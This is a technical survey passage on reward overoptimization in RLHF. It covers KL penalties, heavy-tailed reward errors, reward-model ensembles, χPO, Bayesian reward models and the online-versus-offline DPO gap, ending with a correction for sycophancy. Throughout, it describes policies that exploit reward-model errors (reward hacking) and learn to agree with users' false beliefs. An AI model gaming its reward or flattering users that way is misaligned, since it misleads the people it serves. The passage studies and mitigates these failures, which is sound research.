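Evidence from people is scarcer because tracing a curve requires so many labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues describe most earlier reports of overoptimization in RLHF as anecdotal. The drop in engagement with version 12 of Meta's character model occurred in real use, but it is a single data point on a behavioural measure, and other changes may have contributed. Simulations also leave out one source of error. Gao and colleagues point out that labellers may choose answers that only appear to do what they want, and a gold model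 trained on such choices would give those answers high scores.

### The KL penalty

When rewards are bounded, a KL penalty limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference policy, but it doesn't tightly limit the reward error. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 3.17 nats and a $\sqrt{C(\pi)}$ of 5.7, so its average error can be up to 5.7 times the error on the data. Suppose another policy gives one response half the time, where the reference policy gives it once in 2,300 tries, and otherwise follows the reference policy. Its divergence is almost the same as best-of-64's, but its $\sqrt{C(\pi)}$ is 24.

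In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like early stopping. It made training settle earlier on the same curve but didn't raise the gold reward at any given divergence. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with open models and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model, preventing a decline required a penalty of $\beta = 0.2$, which made the final policy considerably worse than a well-chosen smaller penalty did. Still, some penalty for moving away from the reference policy is better than none. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that well-tuned runs with a KL penalty stayed stable, while runs that rewarded varied output instead were prone to overoptimization.

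### Errors that no KL penalty can contain

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that even a very strong penalty fails when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding a large value $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose that, for responses from the reference policy, the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A new policy copies the reference policy but, in a fraction $10/t$ of cases, gives a response whose error exceeds $t$. Its average learned reward rises by at least about 10. With $t = 10{,}000$, one response in 1,000 is of this kind, and the KL divergence is about 0.01 nats. With $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, the divergence falls to about 0.00015 nats and the gain remains. However large a developer makes $\beta$, some policy of this kind has a huge learned reward and almost no penalty. Nearly all its responses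 still come from the reference policy, so its true reward has hardly changed.

If the error is light-tailed, with probability $e^{-t}$ of exceeding $t$, the same gain requires about 10 nats no matter how large $t$ is. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. They concede that real errors are probably not independent.

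They examined the scores of two open reward models to see which case applies. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed. For random strings of tokens, the results were ambiguous for Starling, but a smaller Pythia model's scores were light-tailed. They also searched for texts that Starling would score unusually highly. Producing the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two reward models that are now old, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. A developer can also rule out the extreme case by capping the reward.

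### Ensembles of reward models

When the reward models in an ensemble disagree about a response, their scores for it may be unreliable. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Using the lowest score avoids overrating a response as long as at least one of the five models doesn't overrate it.

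For best-of-$n$ with up to 12,500 samples, using the ensemble's lowest score, or its mean score minus a variance penalty, prevented any visible decline in gold reward. With 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold reward over a single model by about 30% when the labels were clean and by up to about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. Using the mean alone still led to overoptimization on the noisy labels. With PPO, the lowest score and the variance penalty reduced the decline, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty of 0.01. That was a twentieth of the penalty required with a single reward model, and it did not noticeably reduce performance.

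Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that a policy trained on an ensemble of reward models approaches the one trained on the true reward as the ensemble grows, provided the models' errors are unbiased. But averaging doesn't remove errors the models share. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, the design-effect formula implies that averaging any number of models can't reduce the error variance by more than half. Penalizing disagreement between models doesn't remove shared errors either, because they are the same in every model.

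Eisenstein and colleagues found that the reward models in an ensemble do share errors. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but neither kind eliminated reward hacking. The ensembles that worked well for Coste and colleagues differed only in fine-tuning, and using a gold model instead of human judges may have made the task easier. Reward models trained on people's choices can share errors that come from the annotators.

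### Chi-squared regularization

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on $C(\pi)$, which is one plus twice the chi-squared divergence. The penalty therefore grows with the quantity that limits the reward error. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. If $z$ is the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to that under the reference policy, χPO uses $z + \log z$ where DPO uses $\log z$. For rewards that span one point and $\beta = 0.1$, a response can become at most roughly 11 times likelier under χPO, compared with about 22,000 times under DPO.

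In a small example, the reference policy gives a decent response (reward 0.5) half the time, an excellent one (reward 1) 0.5% of the time, a bad one (reward 0) 0.5% of the time, and another response with reward 0 otherwise. The developer knows these rewards, except which of the two rare responses is the excellent one. In 13% of datasets of 100 comparisons, neither rare response appears, and the fitted reward may then swap them. If it does, the KL-penalized policy with $\beta = 0.1$ gives the rare bad response 60% of the time and averages a reward of 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.26. With the same mistaken reward, χPO gives the rare bad response 3% of the time and averages 0.47. Raising the KL penalty to $\beta = 0.2$ would increase the KL-penalized policy's average to 0.42, so part of the difference is due to tuning. But Huang and colleagues show that, as the dataset grows, χPO approaches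 the decent response's reward exponentially faster than DPO does, even with the best $\beta$ for each.

In general, for any policy $\pi'$ that one might have hoped to match, and a suitable $\beta$, they prove that χPO's average reward falls short by at most the order of

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi')\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $R$ is the range of the true reward, $V$ bounds the gaps in implicit reward, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. Like the earlier guarantee for pessimism, this one depends only on how well the data cover $\pi'$. It still requires Bradley–Terry preferences and a realizable policy, and the best $\beta$ depends on unknown quantities. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 7 when rewards span one point and 22,000 when they span five.

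Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table gives win rates against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

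χPO was much more forgiving of a weak penalty or long training. But the best results of the two methods differ by less than the margin of error, so a developer who had tuned DPO well would have gained almost nothing. χPO also got worse between two and four passes at $\beta = 0.05$, which is a reminder that the theorem concerns the exact optimum and not the path of a particular training run.

### Bayesian reward models

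A Bayesian reward model, which keeps a distribution over possible rewards instead of a single fitted value, solves this problem in principle. If the prior and the model of human choice are correct, and the policy maximizes the average reward under the posterior (the distribution after seeing the data), the policy's expected true reward equals the reward the model predicts. More optimization can then stop helping, but it can't lower the true reward on average. Aouad and colleagues use this equality in their proof.

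The earlier example with responses A, B and C shows why. Maximum likelihood put C far above the other two after C won a single comparison with B. If the gap between C and B instead has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, its posterior mean is only about 0.4. That is less than A's lead of 1 over B, so the policy correctly favors A.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a neural network, so Yang and colleagues approximate it with a normal distribution around an ordinary fitted reward model, varying only the small added LoRA matrices. They then subtract a multiple of the standard deviation or variance from each score. They tested this with a 70-million-parameter reward model and best-of-$n$ sampling from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. With the ordinary model, the gold reward eventually declined, and the uncertainty penalty improved it considerably at high divergence. The guarantee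 for the exact posterior doesn't carry over to this approximation, which can't represent very different reward functions that fit the data equally well. Duan and colleagues also report a substantial reduction in overoptimization, using a non-negative reward model that learns its uncertainty during training.

### When the decline begins

The theory doesn't give a developer the KL divergence at which to stop. Calculating it from the curves requires fitted coefficients, and for reinforcement learning the answer is very sensitive to them. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 3, the peak is at about 55 nats. If $\beta$ is actually 10% smaller, the peak is at 106 nats. The budget of $\log(pM)$ is also uncertain, because nobody knows $p$ for real prompts. With 300,000 comparisons, it is 12.6 nats if $p = 1$ and 8 nats if $p$ is 1%.

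The divergence at which one model peaks doesn't reliably transfer to another. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence when they used the same reward model. But in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model overoptimized severely at divergences that caused no immediate collapse in the 1-billion and 6.9-billion versions. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the collapse came at about 200 nats, far beyond the 10 nats that best-of-60,000 can reach.

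The usual training measurements don't reveal the peak either. Rafailov and colleagues found that among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate. Under weak penalties, their 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Finding the peak therefore requires new judgments of the policy's answers, which may arrive only after release, as they did for version 12 of Meta's character model.

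## The prediction that training on the model's own samples beats training on a fixed dataset

DPO overoptimizes much as methods with a separate reward model do. But a policy trained on its own samples (online training) has usually reached a higher peak quality than one trained directly on a fixed set of preference comparisons (offline training).

It is puzzling that online training, which uses the policy's own samples, would beat training on a fixed dataset, because both start from the same human comparisons. In online training, a reward model fitted to those comparisons, rather than a person, scores the policy's new responses. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, nothing computed from a dataset can contain more information about people's preferences than the dataset itself. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*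 (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) points out that in ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an online learner has an obvious advantage because it observes true rewards.

### Why the two methods should agree

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that online and offline training return the same policy under ideal conditions. The simplest version leaves out the reference policy and treats a response's log-probability as its reward. Offline training then picks the policy $\hat\pi$ under which the observed comparisons are most probable. Online training first fits a reward model. If the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy, both fits solve the same problem, so the fitted reward is $\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)$. Reinforcement learning then maximizes the average reward plus the policy's entropy $H(\pi)$, which measures how varied its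 responses are:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)\big] + H(\pi) \;=\; -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

The right side is largest when $\pi = \hat\pi$, so reinforcement learning returns the policy that offline training had already found.

The proof requires the reward and policy classes to match, since otherwise the fitted reward may not be the log-probability of any policy in the policy class. When the classes differ, either method can win even with unlimited data. The proof also requires both methods to reach their exact optimum. With a reference policy, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ times the exponential of the fitted reward. A network that can represent each factor might not represent their product, so Swamy and colleagues also assume that the policy class contains this best policy.

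The theorem holds for any number of comparisons and any coverage. But if the data leave several policies tied for best, it guarantees only that both methods have the same set of best policies, and two training runs can end at different policies in that set. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the sets themselves can differ when the reference policy never gives some response, because the DPO loss then allows policies that PPO would never return.

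The data-processing inequality doesn't rule out a gap either. It limits the information available to both methods, but one may use that information less effectively.

### How large the advantage is

Tang and colleagues trained T5 policies with 770 million parameters, using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges and relabelled four public datasets. Online training reached higher peak performance on all four and generally did better at the same KL divergence. Its advantage was largest for summarization and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, which favoured offline training. On the other hand, the model that labelled the online samples took both responses as input together, which a policy cannot do, so the reward and policy classes did not match.

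Xu and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on Llama 2 7B. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%, and the rest were ties. The difference was much larger on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels safety and helpfulness separately, where 99.5% of PPO's answers were safe, compared with 55.4% of DPO's. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised DPO's safety rate to 71.8%. Four rounds of DPO on the model's own responses, labelled by a reward model, raised it to 99.9%, but the resulting policy was much less helpful than PPO's.

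In the same work, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4% of programming-contest problems after PPO and none after DPO. This result has little bearing on the puzzle, because PPO's reward came from test cases, which gave it new information about which programs were correct. PPO also needed careful tuning, so sampling from the current policy doesn't guarantee an improvement. With a small batch and no normalization of its training signal, PPO lowered the same model's success rate on introductory problems in another coding benchmark from 38.6% to 18.0%. With larger batches and two other changes, it instead raised the rate to 44.4%.

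Offline training can perform nearly as well as online training if the developer periodically refreshes the samples. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the response-generating model to the latest weights. An existing reward model ranked the responses to 1,000 chat prompts, and a program checked answers to mathematics problems.

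| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected win rate | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| DPO on samples from the starting model | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO, weights updated every 100 steps | unstable | 58.9% |
| DPO, weights updated every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| DPO, weights updated every step | 83.1% | 58.7% |

On chat, updating every 10 steps worked nearly as well as updating every step. On mathematics, updating only every 100 steps did no harm. The offline and online runs used the same reward model, so having a separate reward model can't by itself explain the 30-point gap on chat. The difference lies in which responses the reward model labelled, although the online runs also received more labels.

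Papers also differ on what counts as offline training. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents with a method it calls offline, to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning. But its own fine-tuned model wrote the candidate solutions, which the team ranked and turned into about 21,000 preference pairs before DPO began. Swamy and colleagues call nearly the same procedure online.

### Control of the KL divergence

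One explanation is that DPO, unlike RLHF, doesn't control the KL divergence on the policy's own samples. HyPO, which adds that control without new labels, raised win rates on Reddit summaries by four to six points. Song and colleagues also tested it on general chat, training the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades two-turn conversations out of 10, the score was 8.10 before training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO.

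*Beyond RLHF* (2025) tests the prediction more directly. One of its methods resembles DPO but drops the reference policy from the preference loss and adds a KL penalty measured on the policy's own samples. The table compares this method with DPO and RLHF on summarizing Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each method's summaries against human-written ones.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
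|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 47.3% | 64.4 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO-like loss with KL penalty | 49.1% | 31.4 |
| Pythia 2.8B | RLHF | 72.0% | 24.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | DPO | 55.6% | 54.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | DPO-like loss with KL penalty | 59.0% | 24.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | RLHF | 82.0% | 24.4 |

For the larger model, the penalized method and RLHF ended at almost the same KL divergence, but their win rates differed by 23 points. Poor control of the average divergence therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap. Poor coverage could still be a cause, because two policies with the same average divergence can differ in which responses they have become more likely to give.

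### Coverage and the order of training

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs the data to cover far more responses than RLHF does. Tang and colleagues tested a simple version of the coverage explanation by saving every labelled pair from an online run and training a new policy on them offline. When they kept the original order, the offline run reproduced the online one. When they shuffled the pairs, the new policy saw the same responses and labels but lost most of the online advantage, except on the Chatbot Arena data.

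This result also bears on the equivalence theorem. Shuffling changes neither the loss nor the pairs, so it can't change the optimum. If the order matters, either training stopped short of the optimum or several policies were equally optimal and the order determined which one training reached. Other evidence in the same study suggests that training stopped short. An optimal policy's implicit reward would rank the policy's own responses by quality, but no trained policy's implicit reward, online or offline, did so significantly better than chance.

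Coverage still matters in some settings. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that trains the policy to imitate the preferred response, training on the shuffled pairs matched online training. With IPO and policies of up to 11 billion parameters, the shuffled pairs also closed much of the gap with online training on two of three tasks. Slight shuffling did not harm even the smaller policies, which agrees with Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that the samples can be a few steps old.

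Offline training on pairs written by the final online policy improved the starting policy only slightly, even though the final policy was much better. Training worked better when the starting policy had written at least one response in each pair. Pairs written entirely by a stronger model may contain little information about the responses a policy currently gives.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* relies on fresh preference labels in every round for its theorem, so it doesn't explain an advantage from training on the model's own samples when the human comparisons stay fixed.

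### A verifier that is easier to learn

Swamy and colleagues propose that the reward model is simpler to learn than the policy. They describe the reward model as a verifier, which judges finished answers, and the policy as a generator, which produces them. In a maze, a verifier only has to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a generator has to learn which way to turn at every square. A language model similarly has to learn which token to choose at each step.

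On this view, online training first finds a simple reward that fits the comparisons and then looks for the best policy under it, while offline training searches all policies, including those that are optimal only for very complicated rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the first stage considers only a set of simple rewards, and the policy class contains the optimal policy for the learned reward, RLHF returns the maximum-likelihood policy among those optimal for some reward in that set. The restriction adds no information about preferences, but it makes better use of limited data if the true reward is simple.

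The explanation has to account for reward models that are as large as the policy and so could express equally complicated functions. Swamy and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first, even when they can represent complicated ones. This assumption about training is plausible, but their theorem does not prove it.

*Beyond RLHF* gives a related argument in the form of error bounds. Write $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal R|$ for the numbers of candidate policies and rewards, and $C_\Pi$ and $C_{\mathcal R}$ for how poorly the data cover each class. Leaving out other factors, the bounds on the KL divergence between the ideal and the trained policy are

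$$\text{DPO-like: } \frac{C_\Pi\log|\Pi|}{n}, \qquad \text{RLHF-like: } \frac{\log|\Pi| + C_{\mathcal R}\log|\mathcal R|}{n}$$

Suppose both coverage constants are 100, $\log|\Pi|$ is 1,000 and $\log|\mathcal R|$ is 100. The error bound is then $100{,}000/n$ for the DPO-like method and $11{,}000/n$ for the other method. If the reward class is as large as the policy class, the second bound becomes $101{,}000/n$ and the advantage disappears. Both are upper bounds, so the larger bound doesn't prove that the DPO-like method makes larger errors.

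### Controlled experiments on summaries

To find out which premise of their theorem fails, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO with the same settings for both online and offline training. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy, learned from the same comparisons and had only one extra layer. For online DPO, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries of each post in a single batch, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair.

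Online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 points, as judged by GPT-4o, and the gap stayed roughly the same when both methods were trained on only a fraction of the comparisons. That is less than half the gap between DPO and RLHF in *Beyond RLHF*. Swamy and colleagues tuned offline DPO heavily and report much better results for it than earlier work, so weak baselines may have inflated some earlier gaps. Their online method is also less fully online than PPO, which keeps sampling as the policy changes.

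They then tested other possible causes one at a time.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training takes more steps | Give both methods the same number | Online still did better |
| Online training exploits the judge | Measure a shared training objective instead of win rate | Online still did better |
| Extra samples make optimization easier | Label samples for almost three times as many prompts | Almost no further gain |
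| Reward models benefit more from varied data | Have the starting policy write every pair | Online DPO still improved the offline policy |
| Reward models are better only on unfamiliar responses | Compare them with policies on held-out pairs from the same dataset | Reward models were already better |

The shared objective combines the likelihood of the data with a KL penalty on the policy's own samples. If an extra round of online DPO improves this objective, offline DPO had not reached the objective's optimum, perhaps partly because the offline loss doesn't include the KL penalty. The test with extra prompts is weaker evidence against an optimization advantage, since the original prompts may already have supplied most of the benefit.

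The test with less varied data is also hard to explain by the verifier alone. When the starting policy wrote all the pairs and GPT-4o labelled them, online DPO from the starting policy did about as well as offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the reward model was only relabelling similar samples. But the online method still had a separate verifier, which should have helped if the verifier alone caused the original gap. The source of the responses may therefore explain much of that gap, since the usual dataset contains summaries from many different policies. Online DPO did help when it started from the offline policy and used new samples from that policy.

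The comparison on held-out pairs supports the verifier explanation more directly. An ordinary reward model predicted preferences better than a policy trained to use its log-probabilities as rewards, and adding DPO's reference policy made the predictions even worse. The models ranked in the same order when each picked the best of many summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked nearly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. Swamy and colleagues take this as a sign that judging summaries is simple, but the large reward models could also have had too few comparisons to use their capacity.

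The verifier explanation predicts that online training should lose its advantage when judging an answer is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. Running online DPO after offline DPO raised the win rate by about one point at most. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a person's reference summary appears, in order, in the model's summary. A perfect verifier would have to contain the reference summary, so writing the best answer would only require copying it out. Online DPO gave no improvement on this task, but another pass of offline DPO gave a slight one, so the policy still had room to improve.

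Both results match the prediction, but other explanations fit them too. Shortening the summaries from 53 tokens to 5 also makes coverage much easier. If a policy gives every token 1.1 times its reference probability, the ratio for the whole response is about 156 at 53 tokens and 1.6 at 5. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have failed to learn a reward that depends on a text it never sees, and bad labels would make online training useless whichever explanation is correct.

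### Predictions made in advance and a test that could decide

The theory before these experiments predicted no gap, since Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO as another way to solve the RLHF problem. Song and colleagues offered their coverage theorem as an explanation after others had reported the gap. But the theorem also led to a new prediction, that a KL penalty on unlabelled samples would improve DPO, and HyPO confirmed this. The bounds in *Beyond RLHF* also came after the observation they explain.

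Swamy and colleagues likewise developed the verifier explanation to fit results they already had, but their predictions for two-word summaries and ROUGE-L were new and could have failed. They also expect a larger gap on tasks that require longer planning, which they didn't test, and no gap with unlimited data. The gap stayed constant as the dataset grew, but they reply that even the full dataset is probably far too small. Without an estimate of how much data is enough, the last prediction is hard to refute.

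A better test would separate the source of the responses from the source of the labels. A developer could fit an ordinary reward model and a DPO policy to the same human comparisons, then run training twice on fresh samples from the policy being trained. The reward model would label the samples in one run, and the DPO policy's implicit reward would label them in the other. The developer would use the same loss and KL penalty in both runs and compare them at equal KL divergence. If the implicit reward worked nearly as well, sampling would explain most of the advantage, and a simpler verifier would not be needed to explain it. If only the reward model's labels helped, that would strongly support the verifier explanation. Retraining on each run's pairs in shuffled order would then show how much of the advantage depends on coverage and how much on the path of optimization.

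Swamy and colleagues have a partial result of this kind. They sampled many summaries from a DPO policy and used a DPO-trained model's implicit reward to pick the best. This raised the win rate, but an ordinary reward model picked significantly better summaries.

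## Which broken assumptions cost the most

Researchers have not yet determined how much poor coverage and incomplete optimization each contribute to the advantage of online training. Ranking all seven assumptions by how much harm their failure does is harder still, because nobody seems to have broken each of them in turn within one pipeline.

The theorems don't provide a way to rank the broken assumptions by how much harm they do. Their bounds multiply worst cases together, so the largest factor in a bound shows where the proof is weakest, which may not be where performance suffers most in practice. For instance, the coverage factor in the RLHF guarantee can reach hundreds of millions at settings where developers train useful models. Most experiments have a different limitation, which is that they vary one assumption and leave the others at whatever values the researchers happened to choose.

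### What a gold reward model leaves out

Simulations with a gold reward model make it easy to vary several things at once, but they build in some of the assumptions in question. One scorer supplies every label, so there is a single set of preferences and a true score for each response. Sun and colleagues even drew their labels from the Bradley–Terry formula. Researchers can add random errors to the labels, and they usually make the gold model much larger than the learned one, which Coste and colleagues describe as a way to imitate preferences too complex for a finite network. These designs include neither annotators who share a bias nor majority preferences that form a cycle.

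*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) compares reward models trained on people's choices with reward models trained on synthetic choices computed from the game's score. With synthetic labels, a bad result means that the reward model fitted poorly or that the agent failed to maximize it. With human labels, it can also come from labeling mistakes or from differences between what people reward and what the game rewards. In the driving game Enduro, both kinds of label produced reward models that tracked the true score well. In Q\*bert, people's labels missed fine distinctions, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two. In Montezuma's Revenge, training succeeded with synthetic labels but failed with human ones. The error that simulated labels remove was therefore negligible in Enduro but decisive in Montezuma's Revenge. Nobody can repeat this comparison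 exactly for helpfulness, because helpfulness has no known score.

### Varying several factors in one setup

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) changed four parts of preference training separately. The experiments started from Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model scored 56.8.

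| Factor | Comparison | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Best of 14 datasets against the worst, with DPO | +9.5 |
| Algorithm | PPO against DPO, averaged over five datasets | +0.7 |
| Reward model | 70 billion parameters against 13 billion, with PPO | +0.6 |
| Training prompts | Extra math and coding prompts, with the larger reward model | −0.4 |

Data had the largest effect, but the researchers also varied it most widely. The datasets differed in annotators, prompts, sources of responses and size, so the 9.5 points can't be attributed to any one assumption. Size alone explains little, since HelpSteer, with about 9,300 comparisons, gave almost the same average as HH-RLHF with 158,500. UltraFeedback provided the cleanest test of labels. Averaging its separate ratings for each aspect of an answer, instead of using its overall rating, raised the score from 60.3 to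 61.0, as much as PPO gained over DPO.

The worst results came from training on human votes from Chatbot Arena. DPO on the 2023 votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, and DPO on a larger set from 2024 cut it to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. PPO on the 2023 votes kept the safety score at 79.4, so the size of the drop depended partly on the algorithm. Programs and language models did all the scoring, so the study doesn't show which policy people would have liked best.

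*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), a larger study, gives a different order. It used about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and mainly measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Li attributes about 50 points to model size, 10 to the type of training, 9 to whether training was online or offline, and 1 to the choice of loss.

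Most of the 50-point gap existed before preference training, when the 7-billion-parameter model already scored 75.8% and the smallest one 19.6%. The online advantage comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the online method reached 58.0% and DPO 49.1%. On MATH, a harder benchmark, the same two policies differed by less than 0.1 points. The figure for the loss is the weakest because the test could only detect large differences. None of the 19 alternatives to DPO beat it significantly, but with five runs each and a typical spread of two points between runs, an alternative would have needed a lead of about six points to pass Li's threshold. SimPO, a variant without a reference policy, was 11.5 points worse than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters but the best method at 7 billion.

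Li's preference pairs all came from the model's own attempts at the training problems, so the study held label quality constant. Its ranking therefore can't show whether label quality matters more or less than the factors it varied.

### Better reward models and better policies

If errors in the reward were the main problem, a more accurate reward model should produce a better policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark on which a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and treated each in turn as the true reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) used 13 reward models to train each of four small language models. *R-Align* (2026) studies generative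 reward models, which write out their judgments.

| Study | Use of the reward model | Correlation between accuracy and the result |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best of 16 responses | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-N | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | 0.61 |
| *R-Align* | RLHF | 0.37 |
| Shang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

A reward model's accuracy predicts performance well for best-of-N but poorly for reinforcement learning. Coverage is a natural explanation, since picking the best of 16 responses keeps the policy within 1.8 nats of KL divergence from the model that generated them, while reinforcement learning can move it much further. Razin and colleagues also warn that benchmark accuracy can mislead, because during training the reward model scores only the policy's own responses.

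The PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, who trained Tulu 3 8B with 17 reward models, fit this explanation. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies when they came from the same branch of the model family as the policy and their training prompts matched those used in PPO. Results dropped sharply when either condition was not met, and some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to help. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run, so their results would not show late declines.

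Other results fit the coverage explanation less well. Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on responses from the model they were about to train, and Shang and colleagues gave more weight to responses that the policy was likely to produce. Neither change consistently improved the predictions. Shang and colleagues offer an explanation based on optimization. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. With exact gradients and a separate logit for each response, the mediocre response's logit at first rises about 90 times as fast as the best one's, and the policy can stall on the mediocre response for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 would lead the policy to the best response sooner, even though that mistake lowers its ordinary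 accuracy.

Shang and colleagues then stopped counting a ranking error when the reward model scored the rejected responses below the policy's average. The new measure usually predicted results better, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4. The figure in *R-Align* is partly due to the narrow range of the accuracies compared, which all lie between 73% and 76%.

The link is much tighter when answers can be checked. *PRIME* (2026) reports that a verifier's accuracy on mathematics and engineering problems explained 92% to 94% of the variation in the policies trained with it. A correct solution stays correct no matter which policy writes it, whereas a learned preference may not carry over to new kinds of answers. For preferences, the studies in the table also measured accuracy and results without asking people to judge the policies. If the labels were wrong, a reward model could count as accurate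 and its policy could score well by the same mistaken standard.

### More data or a different design

Two practical tests for sorting the assumptions are whether more comparisons of the same kind would shrink the resulting error and whether the developer can correct that error by changing the design.

| Broken assumption | Do more comparisons of the same kind help? | What the developer can change |
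|---|---|---|
| Independent annotators: random mistakes | Yes | Attract more careful annotators or repeat labels |
| Independent annotators: a shared bias | No | Recruit different people, or penalize a bias that someone has identified |
| Bradley–Terry formula | Only until the misfit dominates | Use a preference model without scores |
| Realizable model classes | Only until the misfit dominates | Use a larger network, or a separate reward model |
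| Fixed features | Yes, once training can change the features | Train the backbone, with limits |
| Known coverage | No, if the data miss a region of responses | Compare responses from the current policy |
| Single-round data | Little, if old policies wrote the responses | Collect new rounds |
| Exact optimization | Little | Choose better prompts, and select saved versions by new judgments |

Developers often get better results by breaking the assumptions of fixed features, single-round data and exact optimization, and they mainly lose the theoretical guarantee. Larger networks should reduce misspecification, though nobody has measured how much remains. The harm from assuming the Bradley–Terry formula is unknown because nobody has measured how often ordinary preferences form cycles. The assumptions about coverage and labels are therefore the main candidates for the largest practical loss.

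Developers can correct a labelling bias only once they know what it is. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from making a policy more sycophantic. On prompts with a false belief, it subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with the user:

$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference policy's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the same average over its correcting answers. Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.2 higher than every correcting one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy agrees 76% of the time. A penalty of 0.2 on agreeing answers only brings this back to 30%.

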